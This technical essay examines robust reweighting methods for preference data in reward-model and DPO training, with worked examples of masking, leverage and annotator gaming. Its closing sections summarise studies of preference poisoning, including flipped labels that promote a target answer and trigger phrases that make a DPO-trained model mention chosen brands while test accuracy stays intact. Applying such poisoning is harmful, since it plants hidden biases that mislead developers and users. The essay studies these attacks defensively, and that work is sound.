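| Trimming | 94% | 0.4% | 95% |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15% | 35% |
| Shifts with R3M's penalty | 99% | 35% | 19% |

RW-DPO and trimming both did very well. Trimming discards a fixed share of the worst-fitting comparisons and fits the model to the rest. Clear-cut flips are so easy to find that the more elaborate weights added little. The two methods that caught nearly every flip also flagged many correct labels.

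Detection got worse as the flipped labels became less obvious. When labels could be flipped on any pair with a difference of at least 1.5, RW-DPO caught 70% of the flips, with a precision of 83%. Using the settings that allow full reversal, Luo and colleagues reversed 27% of the flips at a minimum difference of 1.5 and 85% at 4.5, and 98% to 99% of the reversals were correct.

When labels were flipped at random on all kinds of pairs, RW-DPO reduced the average relative error in the coefficients from 0.632 for DPO to 0.381. Copas's likelihood, which uses one flip rate for all comparisons, reduced it to 0.385. Neither method much improved the direction of the coefficients, which determines how the model ranks answers. The average angle between the estimated and true directions was 0.383 radians for DPO, 0.378 for RW-DPO and 0.374 for Copas's likelihood. DPO found almost the same ranking as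 the robust methods, but its scores were too close together, much as in Wu's experiment.

The ranking did improve when label flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference and the features had a skewed distribution. Even then, RW-DPO reduced the average angle only modestly, from 0.591 to 0.566, and no method recovered the direction when 40% of labels were flipped.

RW-DPO's clearest advantage over trimming was on data without flipped labels. Its relative error was 0.178, close to the 0.162 of ordinary fitting, while trimming's was 0.722. A team that doesn't know whether its data contains flipped labels would therefore risk much less with RW-DPO than with trimming.

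### Known flips in a language model

For their language-model test, Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by AI models. They flipped 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random and repeated each run three times. A label counts as "sound" here if they did not flip it, so a few sound labels may have been wrong to begin with.

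| Flip rate | Detection | Swamping | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 11% | 24% |
| 20% | 31% | 11% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 13% | 50% |

At a flip rate of 20%, RW-DPO flagged about 1,220 of the 3,970 flipped labels, along with about 1,810 correct ones. Flagging the same number of comparisons at random would have caught about 600 flipped labels, so the margins did contain information about which labels were wrong. They were far less informative than in the clear-cut simulation, where 90% of flags were correct, compared with about 40% here.

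The researchers measured the quality of the trained model separately, using its win rate against DPO trained on unflipped labels, where 50 means equally good. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts. The researchers also measured how often each trained model's implicit scores matched the unflipped labels of held-out comparisons.

| Method | Win rate, no flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | Average accuracy, 10–30% flips |
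|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 65.2% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 66.2% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 64.6% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 62.4% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 63.0% |

cDPO and rDPO each apply a single correction to all comparisons, and Luo and colleagues gave both methods the true flip rate. cDPO softens every label, while rDPO tries to remove the average effect of the flips from the loss. *PLC-DPO* uses each comparison's margin to estimate whether the label is correct, flipped or a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses.

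With 30% of the labels flipped, RW-DPO still produced a model that the judge preferred to one trained with DPO on unflipped labels. This required two passes through the data. After one pass, with a different cut, RW-DPO's win rate fell from 46.2 at 10% flips to 31.6 at 30%, and PLC-DPO's fell in the same way.

### Did finding the flips improve the model?

The results for PLC-DPO are the main reason to doubt that the improvement comes from finding flipped labels. Its win rate averaged 54.0 across the three flip rates, against 54.1 for RW-DPO. But with 20% of labels flipped, Luo and colleagues found that exactly 20% of PLC-DPO's total correction fell on flipped comparisons, as it would if the correction were spread at random, compared with 43% for RW-DPO. If the improvement came from finding flips, RW-DPO should have done noticeably better than PLC-DPO.

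The comparison is imperfect because Luo and colleagues used the weights that RW-DPO applied during its second pass, but had to recompute PLC-DPO's corrections from the final model, which had already trained on every flipped label twice. Those corrections may have targeted the flipped labels more accurately earlier in training.

The counts for RW-DPO support the same conclusion without relying on PLC-DPO. If RW-DPO had removed every flagged comparison at the 20% flip rate, 2,750 of the remaining 16,820 labels, or 16%, would still have been flipped. Plain DPO had a win rate of 45.9 with 10% flips and 41.7 with 20%, so it would probably score about 43 with 16%. RW-DPO scored 53.7. Removing the flagged labels should help more than their number suggests, because they contradict the model most strongly, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole ten-point gap.

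RW-DPO also beat DPO by 2.8 points, and PLC-DPO beat it by 3.8, when the researchers flipped no labels. Errors already in UltraFeedback could explain some of these gains. But RW-DPO's lead over DPO grew to 20.6 points when 30% of labels were flipped, so it must somehow counteract the flips even though it misses most of them.

One likely explanation is that random flips mainly shrink the margins, and discounting labels that contradict the model widens them again. If so, a method can repair much of the damage without identifying the wrong labels. In DPO, larger margins mean that the model has moved further from its starting point, which may raise its win rate with this judge. The results for the simpler methods fit this explanation: cDPO, which weakens each label's effect on training, had the lowest win rate, and rDPO, which strengthens that effect, did better than plain DPO. Running plain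 DPO for longer, or with a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference model, would help test this.

The methods' ranking by accuracy is almost the reverse of their ranking by win rate. cDPO had the highest accuracy and the lowest win rate, while RW-DPO and PLC-DPO had the highest win rates and the lowest accuracies. At a flip rate of 30%, RW-DPO's accuracy was 61.2%, compared with 65.3% for plain DPO.

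The accuracy figures are arguably more relevant for training a separate reward model, because a reward model is used to tell better answers from worse ones. RW-DPO was slightly less accurate than leaving the flipped labels alone. Accuracy isn't decisive either, since Wu found that it can stay nearly constant while a reward model becomes less useful for choosing among many answers. The RW-DPO results therefore don't show whether the method would improve a reward model.

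### Flips that follow a pattern

Random flips are easy to simulate, but real errors often depend on the answers. For example, annotators may make more mistakes when answers are long. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested DPO on flips of this kind. They used a logistic model to assign each comparison a flip probability based on features such as the answers' lengths, then flipped every comparison whose probability was at least 0.8.

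FA-DPO estimates a flip probability for each comparison from its features and substitutes it for 1 − w in the RW-DPO likelihood. FA-DPO can therefore learn that one type of comparison is unreliable, even if individual residuals are not suspicious. Training alternates between updating the flip model and the language model.

*ROPO* (2024) is the most useful comparison. It alternates between training with a noise-tolerant loss and filtering out preference pairs by the size of their losses, much like an IRLS loop that can set weights to zero. The table shows accuracy on unflipped test labels and win rate against the starting model, both in percent, after 40% of the training labels were flipped.

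| Model and dataset | DPO: accuracy / win rate | ROPO: accuracy / win rate | FA-DPO: accuracy / win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9 / 64.4 | 54.1 / 67.3 | 70.8 / 69.8 |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 58.6 / 26.9 | 62.0 / 49.2 | 98.8 / 78.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0 / 56.1 | 66.6 / 50.3 | 78.9 / 68.5 |

ROPO's accuracy was only two or three points above DPO's. When every comparison of a certain type has a reversed label, a model can learn the reversal as a general rule, and those labels then stop producing large losses. FA-DPO lost almost no accuracy, because its flip model could learn the same rule and treat the reversals as annotator errors.

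The test favoured FA-DPO because the method used the same kind of features that determined the flips. Xu and colleagues made the task somewhat harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features, but the flips still followed a fixed rule. A real project would have to guess which features its annotators' errors depend on. A flip model that uses length could also treat a real preference for short answers as a pattern of errors.

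Accuracy and win rate also diverged here. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, the Pythia model trained with plain DPO was barely better than chance at identifying which of two answers had been preferred, yet it beat its starting model 64% of the time. On the same dataset with no added flips, FA-DPO was almost five points more accurate than DPO, but their win rates were nearly the same.

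## When does reweighting settle on the wrong answer?

Reweighting settles on the wrong answer when the first fit is too close to the bad labels. Each pass computes its weights from the previous fit, so a wrong fit gives the bad labels high weights, and those weights keep the next fit wrong. Random flips rarely pull the first fit that far, but flips that follow a pattern can, even when they are a minority of the labels.

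### One dataset, two stable answers

Suppose we fit a line through the origin, y = b·x, to a hundred observations that all have x = 1, with only the slope b to estimate. Sixty observations are correct and have y = 1, which implies a slope of 1, while the other forty are wrong and have y = −1, which implies a slope of −1. The loop uses Tukey's bisquare weights with a fixed cut-off of 1.5, which give zero weight to any observation more than 1.5 from the fitted line.

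Least squares gives a slope of 0.2. The honest observations are then 0.8 away from the line and get a weight of 0.51, while the bad ones are 1.2 away and get 0.13. Refitting with these weights gives a slope of 0.71. The bad observations are now 1.71 away, so they get zero weight, and the next fit gives a slope of exactly 1.

If the loop starts at −0.9 instead, every honest observation is 1.9 away and gets zero weight, while the bad ones are 0.1 away and keep 99% of their weight. The next fit is −1, which is even further from the honest observations, so the loop stays there.

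The loop ends at a slope of 1 if it starts above about −0.09, and at −1 if it starts below that. For example, it reaches 1 from a start of 0, but from −0.1 it moves through −0.12, −0.20, −0.43 and −0.97 on its way to −1.

You can't tell from the final weights which of these has happened, because in both cases one group fits perfectly and the other has zero weight. The total bisquare loss does differ, since it is 15 at a slope of 1, where forty observations are left unexplained, and 22.5 at −1, where sixty are. But the loss rises to about 31 in between, and no pass can increase it, so a loop that has reached −1 can't move to 1.

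### Masking

The least-squares start worked partly because 1.5 was a convenient cut-off. The usual cut-off is 4.685 times a robust scale computed from the current residuals. At a slope of 0.2, the median absolute residual is 0.8, which gives a scale of 1.19 and a cut-off of 5.6. The honest observations then get a weight of 0.96 and the bad ones 0.91. If the loop recomputes the scale at every pass, it settles at a slope of 0.23 and never discards any observations.

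The bad observations have reduced their own residuals and increased those of the good observations until the two groups look much alike, an effect called masking. If the same loop starts at 0.9, the cut-off is 0.69 and all forty bad observations drop out at once.

A classical check for outliers is to refit without the suspect observation and see how badly the new fit predicts it. She and Owen explain that this works for a single outlier but can fail for several, because the remaining outliers keep the fit close to where it was. Removing one of the forty bad observations changes the least-squares slope only from 0.20 to 0.21.

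Cross-fitting has the same weakness. If each of five folds contains twelve honest and eight bad observations, each model trains on 48 honest and 32 bad ones, and its slope is again 0.2. Cross-fitting works much better if one fold contains all the bad observations, because the model used to weight them was trained without them. Keeping all of an annotator's comparisons in one fold achieves this for a single bad annotator, but not for several who make the same mistake.

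### Leverage

An observation has high leverage if its features are unusual or extreme enough that it can change the fit a lot. In this one-slope model, an observation's leverage under least squares is its x² divided by the sum of x² over all observations.

We can also replace the forty bad observations with thirty at x = 5, y = −5, which is still on the line of slope −1. They are now only a third of the data, but each has 25 times the leverage of an honest observation, and the least-squares slope is −0.85. The honest observations are 1.85 away from that line and get zero weight. The bad ones are 0.74 away and keep more than half their weight, so the next fit has slope −1. This time the wrong answer comes from the usual starting point, least squares, rather than an unlucky one.

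Switching to a convex loss, such as absolute error, removes the dependence on the start. A convex loss has no separate valleys, so a fit that moves downhill can't get trapped in the wrong one. But the total absolute error in this dataset is

60·|1 − b| + 150·|1 + b|,

which is 300 at a slope of 1 and 120 at −1. The best fit is therefore wrong from any start. Each bad observation counts for five honest ones, so thirteen of them would be enough.

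| Method | Slope with 40 bad at x = 1 | Slope with 30 bad at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.2 | −0.85 |
| Absolute error, any start | 1 | −1 |
| Bisquare, least-squares start | 1 | −1 |
| Bisquare, start at 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bisquare, start at −0.9 | −1 | −1 |

With a convex loss, reweighting can start anywhere and still minimize the loss, but outliers with high leverage can distort the resulting fit. Redescending weights can discard those outliers, but only if the starting fit is good enough. In the second dataset, the total bisquare loss is lower at the right slope, 11.25 against 22.5, but reweighting never reaches that slope from the least-squares fit.

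Redescending weights can also work under a small amount of leverage. With seven bad observations at x = 5 (about 10% of the data), the bisquare loop recovers a slope of 1 from the least-squares start. This agrees with Wang's simulation, which also had 10% corruption. With fourteen bad observations, the loop ends at a slope of −1.

### Breakdown points

An estimator's breakdown point is the largest share of bad data it tolerates before its answer can become arbitrarily wrong. Minimising absolute error has a breakdown point of 50%, like the median, when every x is the same, but zero when x can vary. A single bad observation beyond x = 60 outweighs all sixty good ones, and the fitted line passes through it whether that takes a slope of −1 or −1,000.

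*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) gives a breakdown point of 0% for both absolute-error regression and M-estimators, the family that includes Huber's method. Generalised M-estimators were the first to exceed this, but their breakdown point falls to zero as the number of features grows. That is discouraging for reward models, whose last layer typically has thousands of features.

Least trimmed squares, which fits only the part of the data it can fit best, has a breakdown point of about 50%, according to *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008). It would give a slope of 1 in both datasets here, since the bad observations are never a majority. This would be an excellent starting point for redescending weights, and most of the best robust methods begin with such a fit. The obstacle is the computation required, which She and Owen note typically grows exponentially with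 the number of features. They add that most published examples have ten or fewer features.

Discarding everything with unusual features isn't a solution either. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* distinguishes bad leverage points from good ones, which have unusual features but follow the same pattern as the other data. Its example of bad leverage points is four giant stars in a dataset of ordinary ones. The giants aren't measurement errors but a different kind of star. Similarly, a comparison about a rare kind of prompt may have high leverage and a sound label.

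In preference data, extreme values can come from the difference between two answers' features, but not from the label. Suppose annotators compare sixty pairs of answers that differ by 1 on some feature, and choose the answer with more of it in 44 of them. Ordinary reward-model training gives the feature a coefficient of 1.0. Adding one comparison with a flipped label, whose answers differ by 100, lowers the coefficient to about −0.02, so the model no longer favors the feature.

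The flipped label then has the smallest residual, because the fitted model gives it a probability of 86% and every other label about 50%. R3M with λ = 0.3 would leave the flipped comparison at full weight and reduce the weights of the others to about 0.6. A hundredfold difference is unrealistic, but a group of moderately unusual comparisons with the same error could have a similar effect.

### Loosening the cap in stages

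The bad observations in these examples all follow one alternative line, which Mukhoty and colleagues call a fake model. Their loop gives each observation a weight of 1/|residual|, up to a maximum M, and they use the fake model to argue against using any single value of M.

If M is small, nearly every observation gets the same weight and the result is close to least squares. In the first dataset, M = 0.5 leaves the slope at 0.2. If M is large and the loop starts near the fake model, the bad observations have tiny residuals and so get enormous weights. With M = 10¹² and a start at −1, the first pass moves the slope by about 1.5 × 10⁻¹², and each later pass multiplies its distance from −1 by about 1.5. The loop would eventually escape because the underlying loss is convex, but this would take about 70 passes, and a program that stops when the estimate barely changes would stop after the first.

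Mukhoty and colleagues' answer is to loosen the cap in stages. Their method, STIR (stagewise-truncated IRLS), works like this:

1. Start anywhere, with a low cap M.
2. Run the reweighting loop until the changes are small.
3. Multiply M by a constant η greater than 1 and continue from the current fit.

While the cap is low, no group can get very large weights, so the honest majority has more influence on the fit because it is larger. Once the fit has moved towards the honest observations, a higher cap lets them gain weight. On the first dataset, starting from the fake slope of −1 and doubling M from 0.5 each time the fit settles gives slopes of 0.2, 0.33, 0.67, 0.83 and 0.92.

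They also prove that STIR recovers the true coefficients from any start, with high probability, if the share of bad observations is at most c/(2.88η + c). The constant c depends on how the features are distributed. For independent Gaussian features it is at least 0.68, so the breakdown point exceeds 1/5.25, or about 19%, as η approaches 1. Doubling the cap at each stage (η = 2), as in the example, lowers it to about 11%. The example succeeds with 40% bad observations, a share too high for the theorem to cover.

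Mukhoty and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the adversary must choose which observations to corrupt before seeing any features, but can then pick the false values with full knowledge of the data and the true model. This prevents the adversary from singling out observations with high leverage. The assumption excludes the second dataset, where all the bad observations are at x = 5. STIR would also end at −1 there, because its loss approaches absolute error as the cap rises. The proof can be extended to an adversary who sees the features first, but with a lower breakdown point.

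The theorem also assumes that honest observations have no noise. With Gaussian noise, the guaranteed breakdown point falls to 1/12.25, or about 8%, and the remaining error stays proportional to the noise no matter how much data there is. In the team's experiments, STIR no longer separated good observations from bad ones once the noise was large enough, and ordinary least squares did better. Preference labels are very noisy, since more than a quarter of honest labels contradict the true scores when the two scores differ by 1.

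SVAM, a later method from Mukhoty, Dey and Kar's *Corruption-tolerant Algorithms for Generalized Linear Models* (2022), extends the staged approach to logistic regression, which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model. It weights each label by the probability that the current model gives it, but starts with a flattened version of that probability. For a preference comparison, the weight would be σ(β·margin), with β growing from stage to stage. At β = 0.1, labels at margins of +4 and −4 get similar weights, 0.60 and 0.40. At β = 1, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, the same as weighting by σ(margin) gives from the first pass.

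For least squares, SVAM provably tolerates up to 18% corruption if the adversary can't choose which observations to corrupt based on their features, but only 0.36% if it can. The logistic version has no proven breakdown point. In simulations, its error was about a tenth of that of its competitors, excluding a fit to the clean labels alone, and keeping β fixed gave worse results.

However, every label in those simulations matched the true model exactly unless the researchers had flipped it. With real preference labels, a growing β would give honest minority choices almost no weight and exaggerate the scores, as σ(margin) weights do.

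### Are the annotators wrong, or the model?

RW-DPO can reverse labels as well as discount them, which creates a second solution of a different kind. As with Crowd-BT, changing the sign of all the model's scores, or reversing every label, leaves the probability of the labels unchanged if every reliability w is also replaced with 1 − w. A model that treats the annotators as reliable and an opposite model that treats their labels as reversed therefore fit the data equally well.

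According to Luo and colleagues, only the penalty and the starting point favour trusting the annotators. With c = 1 and w_sat = 0.3, fully reversing a label adds about 1.03 to the penalty. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 labels are flipped. Reversing those 2,000 adds about 2,070 to the penalty, while trusting them and reversing the other 8,000 adds about 8,280. The algorithm never compares these totals directly. It starts from an ordinary DPO fit, which normally agrees with most labels, and improves the solution nearest to that fit.

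The penalty favours the majority, but this may be the majority within one kind of comparison rather than across the whole dataset. Suppose 800 of the 10,000 comparisons are about code, 500 of these are flipped, and the model scores code with features it uses for nothing else. Only 5% of all labels are wrong, but most of the code labels are, so the first fit learns the reversed preference for code. The penalty then favours keeping that preference, and the 300 correct labels look suspicious.

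### Flips that tilt the first fit

Flipped labels can lead the fit to the wrong answer without being a majority in any such group. Luo and colleagues describe a case where the flipped comparisons are exactly those on which the true preference and some other rule disagree, so the recorded labels follow the other rule.

To make this concrete, suppose answers differ only in accuracy and length. The differences are independent and normally distributed, and both are measured in standard deviations. Careful annotators always choose the more accurate answer. Now flip the label whenever the less accurate answer is longer by more than 1.4 times its deficit in accuracy. This affects 20% of the comparisons. Every recorded label now agrees with the score

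0.81 × accuracy + 0.59 × length.

DPO would learn this score, which points 36 degrees away from the true one. Every label is consistent with it, so every reliability stays at 1 and RW-DPO flags none of them. Luo and colleagues conclude that their method stays near a tilted starting point like this one. No other method could recover the true score from these labels alone, because honest annotators who preferred longer responses would have produced the same labels.

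Random flips at the same rate would do far less damage, because they mainly shrink DPO's scores. If the features are distributed symmetrically in all directions, the scores still point in the right direction on average, which is all RW-DPO needs to start well. Flips that depend on features don't always tilt that direction either. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, flips concentrated along an irrelevant feature tilted it when the features were skewed, but not when they were Gaussian.

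Those skewed simulations show how much reweighting can repair. The table gives the average angle between the estimated and true directions.

| Labels flipped | DPO | RW-DPO | Ordinary fit to the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16° | 14° | 9° |
| 20% | 24° | 22° | 9° |
| 30% | 37° | 36° | 9° |
| 40% | 58° | 59° | 9° |

At a flip rate of 10%, RW-DPO removed about 28% of the extra error that the flips had caused. It removed 18% at a flip rate of 20%, 4% at 30%, and none at 40%. The method helped least where the first fit was worst, as expected, because the loop takes its weights from that fit. The other methods did no better at 40%, so a different weighting rule probably wouldn't have solved the problem.

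The theory behind RW-DPO has the same limit. Luo and colleagues assume that the initial fit's direction approaches the true direction as the dataset grows, and prove that the reweighting passes then keep it close. Their bound on the error in direction more than triples with each pass, so the theorem doesn't show that extra passes improve a good initial fit or correct a bad one.

For a language model, reweighting starts from what the model has learned by the end of the short warm-up. A model at that stage may rely heavily on simple cues such as length. If annotators' mistakes favour the same cues, whether by accident or by design, reweighting will tend to give those mistakes high weights. The language-model runs don't test this, because the researchers flipped the labels at random.

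## How can annotators game the weights?

A small residual shows that a label agrees with the current model, not that it is honest. Annotators can therefore keep their weight by agreeing with the model on most comparisons and lying on a few, or by lying only where the answers are nearly equal. In sensor networks, where similar weighting has a longer history, researchers found that a few colluding sensors could control the result. On preference data, flipping 0.3% of the labels made a language reward model score the attacker's chosen answer above the others, and removing the labels with the largest losses did not help. Nobody seems to have tested a residual-based rule for preference labels against an attacker who knows the rule and plans around it.

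### Agreement without honesty

Suppose again that honest annotators contradict the fitted scores 28% of the time and that every pair has the same score difference. One annotator always picks the answer that the model would score higher, without judging the answers. Annotators rarely see the scores, but they may be able to guess them from cues such as length. If the rule weights each label by σ(margin), this copier's labels get an average weight of 0.72 and an honest annotator's get 0.60, so the copier gets about 20% more weight despite adding no information.

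If a project pays or keeps annotators according to their weights, honest people have a reason to copy too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand how a project combines their labels, and treats data collection as an incentive-design problem. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites a scheme by Hao and Duan that instead uses weights to encourage truthful reports, adjusting each annotator's weight over time.

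People may also misreport because they want their favourite to win. Both works note that standard training on comparisons implicitly follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how many pairwise votes they win. Suppose five annotators each compare answers A, B and C in all three pairings. Three prefer A to B to C, and two prefer B to A to C. With honest labels, A wins 8 of its 10 votes and B wins 7, so the Bradley–Terry model puts A first. If the two who favour B falsely report preferring C to A, A wins only 6 votes, and the model scores B 0.30 higher than A.

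R3M with λ = 0.3 increases B's lead to 0.55, even though these two false labels have the largest residuals in the fit (0.78) and R3M reduces their influence by more than half. B's lead grows because R3M also caps the three honest labels that prefer A to B. If R3M capped only the false labels, A would be slightly ahead again.

### Local majorities on rare topics

Attackers can deliberately recreate the situation in the earlier code example, where most labels on one topic were flipped although few were overall. Suppose that in a dataset of 40,000 comparisons, ten labels cover a rare topic and eight of them, or 0.02% of the dataset, are hostile. If nothing else in the data affects the scores on this topic, the fitted margin is log(8/2) = 1.39 in the hostile direction. The two honest labels then have residuals of 0.8 and the hostile ones 0.2, so a rule based on residuals down-weights the honest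 labels. Halving their weight raises the margin to log(8/1) = 2.08. R3M with λ = 0.3 would settle at 2.51.

Assigning comparisons at random makes such a local majority hard to achieve. If 5% of annotators are hostile and each label on the topic comes from a randomly chosen person, the chance that six or more of the ten labels come from hostile annotators is about three in a million. This protection disappears when people choose what to label or write their own prompts, as visitors to a public voting site do. Reward models also share features between topics, so honest labels on related questions may keep the scores from shifting, but this can't be relied on for an unusual topic.

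### Earning trust elsewhere

Judging annotators by their whole record helps much less against someone who lies on ten of 200 comparisons and is honest on the rest than against someone who is always hostile. If all ten lies contradict the model, the annotator's contradiction rate rises from 28% to 31.6%, an increase of just over one standard deviation. About one honest annotator in eight would have a rate at least that high by chance.

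If every pair had the same score difference, Crowd-BT would estimate this annotator's quality η at about 0.92. The ten false labels would keep roughly three-quarters of their usual influence on the scores. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch this annotator would also penalise many honest annotators.

The attacker must supply nineteen honest labels for every false one, and those labels improve the model, so damaging the scores across the board takes a lot of work. An attacker who targets a single topic, brand or politician faces less of an obstacle, because a few false labels from each of several trusted accounts can form a local majority there. Checking contradiction rates by topic could catch these labels only if the project knew which topic to check and had more than about ten labels per person on it.

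### Nudging the close calls

An annotator can also avoid large residuals. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one mentions a certain brand. Honest annotators choose each answer half the time, while a hostile group that supplies 10% of the labels always chooses the one with the brand. That answer then gets 55% of the labels, which gives it a reward margin of log(55/45) = 0.20. The hostile labels have residuals of 0.45, lower than the 0.55 for honest labels that favor the other answer.

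With a robust scale of 1 and a cutoff of 0.85, RW-DPO would keep all these labels at full weight, and the bias would stay at 0.20. R3M with λ = 0.3, which exaggerates majorities, would raise the margin to 1.12, as if 75% of people preferred the branded answer.

Even a bias of 0.20 can change a chatbot's behaviour, because a chatbot trained to maximise the score will mention the brand whenever doing so doesn't lower the score in some other way. Strong preferences are much harder to reverse. If the true score difference is 2, the hostile group would need to supply 43% of the labels to make the worse answer score higher.

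This kind of bias is easy to detect if you know which feature to test. Across 25 evenly matched pairs, an honest annotator with no preference for the brand has about a 1 in 34 million chance of choosing the branded answer every time. But residuals don't show which feature to test, and a person who sincerely likes the feature would leave the same record as someone paid to promote it.

### When honest annotators lose weight

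Once hostile labels have shifted the fitted model, honest annotators start to look unreliable. If the model's preferences have reversed on a fifth of the comparisons an honest annotator labelled, that annotator contradicts the model on 72% of those comparisons and 28% of the rest, or 36.8% overall. Over 200 labels, this is 2.8 standard deviations above the normal rate of 28%. A hostile annotator who matches the reversed preferences on that fifth and labels the rest honestly contradicts the model at the normal rate.

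If all pairs again had the same score difference, Crowd-BT would give the honest annotator an η of about 0.80. Their labels would keep 68% of their usual influence when they agree with the model and 46% when they contradict it. This reduction applies to every comparison the person labelled, including those where the scores are still right, so an attack on one topic can reduce honest annotators' influence on all other topics.

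The extra contradictions fall on one topic, so if many otherwise reliable annotators make them, the model may well be wrong on that topic. But sincere dissenters produce the same pattern.

### Colluding sensors

Iterative filtering combines readings from sensor networks or ratings from people, giving more weight to sources closer to the consensus. Sensors are often unattended, so an attacker may capture several and make them report false values. *Secure Data Aggregation Technique for Wireless Sensor Networks* (2015) found that several existing filtering methods resisted collusion far better than plain averaging, but were still vulnerable to an attack designed for them.

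The attack exploits the first pass, when all sensors have equal weight and the estimate is their plain average. Suppose seven honest sensors read 20, two captured sensors report 50, and a third captured sensor reports 26.67, the average of all ten readings. If weights are inversely proportional to distance from the estimate, the third captured sensor gets nearly all the weight. Even if it missed the average by 0.01, its weight would be 100, compared with 0.15 for each honest sensor and 0.04 for each of the other two captured sensors. It would then hold 99% of the total weight, and the loop would settle near 26.67.

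Starting from the median defeats this attack. The median is 20, so the honest sensors are at distance zero and determine the estimate. Limiting the weights also works in this example. Huber's weights with a threshold of 1 never exceed 1, and they bring the estimate from the same bad starting point of 26.67 back to 20.43. R3M and RW-DPO also never give a comparison more than full weight, so a single label could not dominate their fit in this way.

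Ordinary tests had barely revealed the problem. In *Credibility Propagation for Robust Data Aggregation in WSNs*, Rezvani, Ignjatovic and colleagues (2014) took a day of temperature readings from 23 real sensors and replaced the readings from 20% of the sensors with false values. In one test the false values were random. In the other, the compromised sensors reported the highest temperature at a few chosen moments and the lowest at all others. The table shows how far the estimated temperature moved on average, in degrees.

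| Method | Random values | Promotion of chosen moments |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.20 | 1.11 |
| Weight inversely proportional to squared distance | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Weight equal to a constant minus squared distance | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| CrPr, the team's new method | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Inverse-distance weighting reduced the damage from promotion by about 90% against these simple attacks. But an attacker who knew how the weights worked could make the same rule favour a false reading.

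The 2015 paper addresses this by replacing the plain average with a better initial estimate, which also made the methods more accurate and faster to converge. CrPr instead bases each sensor's credibility on how likely the other sensors would have been to produce its readings. It also looks for colluders by testing whether each sensor's errors follow a normal distribution. In simulations with up to eight colluders among 23 sensors, CrPr was nearly as accurate as without an attack. It clearly beat the rule that subtracts squared distance from a constant, which had been the least sensitive of four older methods. However, Rezvani and colleagues used the attack designed for the older methods, so this result is little evidence of how CrPr would perform against an attacker who plans around it.

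Neither remedy carries over easily to preference labels. Honest sensors report nearly the same temperature, so their median is a reliable starting point. With several labels per comparison, the equivalent is a majority vote, which hostile annotators would win wherever they outnumber honest ones. With one label per comparison, there is no median to take. CrPr's test for normal errors does suggest a useful check for annotators who agree with the model too often. A copier who never contradicts the scores over 200 comparisons is almost nine standard deviations below the honest disagreement rate of 28%. A careful copier could avoid detection by adding some random disagreement.

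### What attackers can achieve with a few labels

The best evidence on separate reward models comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*. They flipped a small share of carefully chosen labels to promote one target answer, then measured how often the reward model scored that target above other answers. In most tests the target was the hardest answer to promote, the one that a model trained on clean labels had scored lowest.

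| Task | Labels flipped | Success of the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot answers, LLaMA-7B | 0.3% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews, neural network | 1% | 60–70% |
| Amazon reviews, neural network | 5% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews, linear model | 10% | 100% |
| Simulated robot, Hopper | 10% | about 90% |
| Simulated robots, Reacher and Walker2D | 10% | just over 50% |
| Atari games | 5% | nearly 50% |

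The language dataset has about 30,000 comparisons, so 0.3% is about 90 labels. Nine annotators could supply that many by each lying on ten of their 200 comparisons, without having an unusual contradiction rate. Wu and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to repetition in the dataset, where the same prompts and answers appear in many comparisons. A dataset with fewer repeats might be harder to attack. They ran the language experiment only once because of its cost, but repeated the others five times.

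The effect carried over to a chatbot trained with the poisoned reward model. Without an attack, the chatbot gave a randomly chosen target answer less than 1% of the time. Flipping 1% of the labels raised this to 93%, and flipping 5% raised it to 99%.

Accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, so a developer who checked only that number would probably have missed the attack. *SAFER* (2025) reports a similar result for reward models with one and three billion parameters. Flipping 0.5% to 5% of the labels, chosen to affect safety, substantially lowered the models' safety scores but preserved their general chat scores.

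These attacks need far fewer labels to cause harm than the random flips in *Aligning to Illusions*, because an attacker can aim every label at one target.

An attacker may not need many accounts. Wu and colleagues note that 70 annotators produced a safety dataset with about 330,000 question–answer pairs. If they split the work equally, four of them would control nearly 6% of the labels. In the robot and Atari tests, attacks weakened fairly slowly as attackers saw less of the data.

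*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO on 22 language models against a stronger attacker, who can edit prompts and answers as well as labels. In one test, the attacker altered 3% of the comparisons by adding a short phrase to the prompt and making the preferred answer mention a target such as Tesla or Starbucks. Across four targets, the phrase raised the share of answers that mentioned the target by an average of 0.7 percentage points in the most resistant model and 82 in the most vulnerable. Without the phrase, most models behaved almost normally. Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model and 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model.

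Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned data from 0.01% to 5% in three models. According to their fitted curves, each additional percentage point multiplied the frequency of the target by 1.8 to 6.

Nearly every comparison that contains a hidden phrase of this kind is poisoned, so the bad labels form an extreme local majority and can have small residuals, as with the patterned flips in the ROPO test. An annotator who can only choose between two given answers couldn't carry out this attack, but someone who supplies whole comparisons could.

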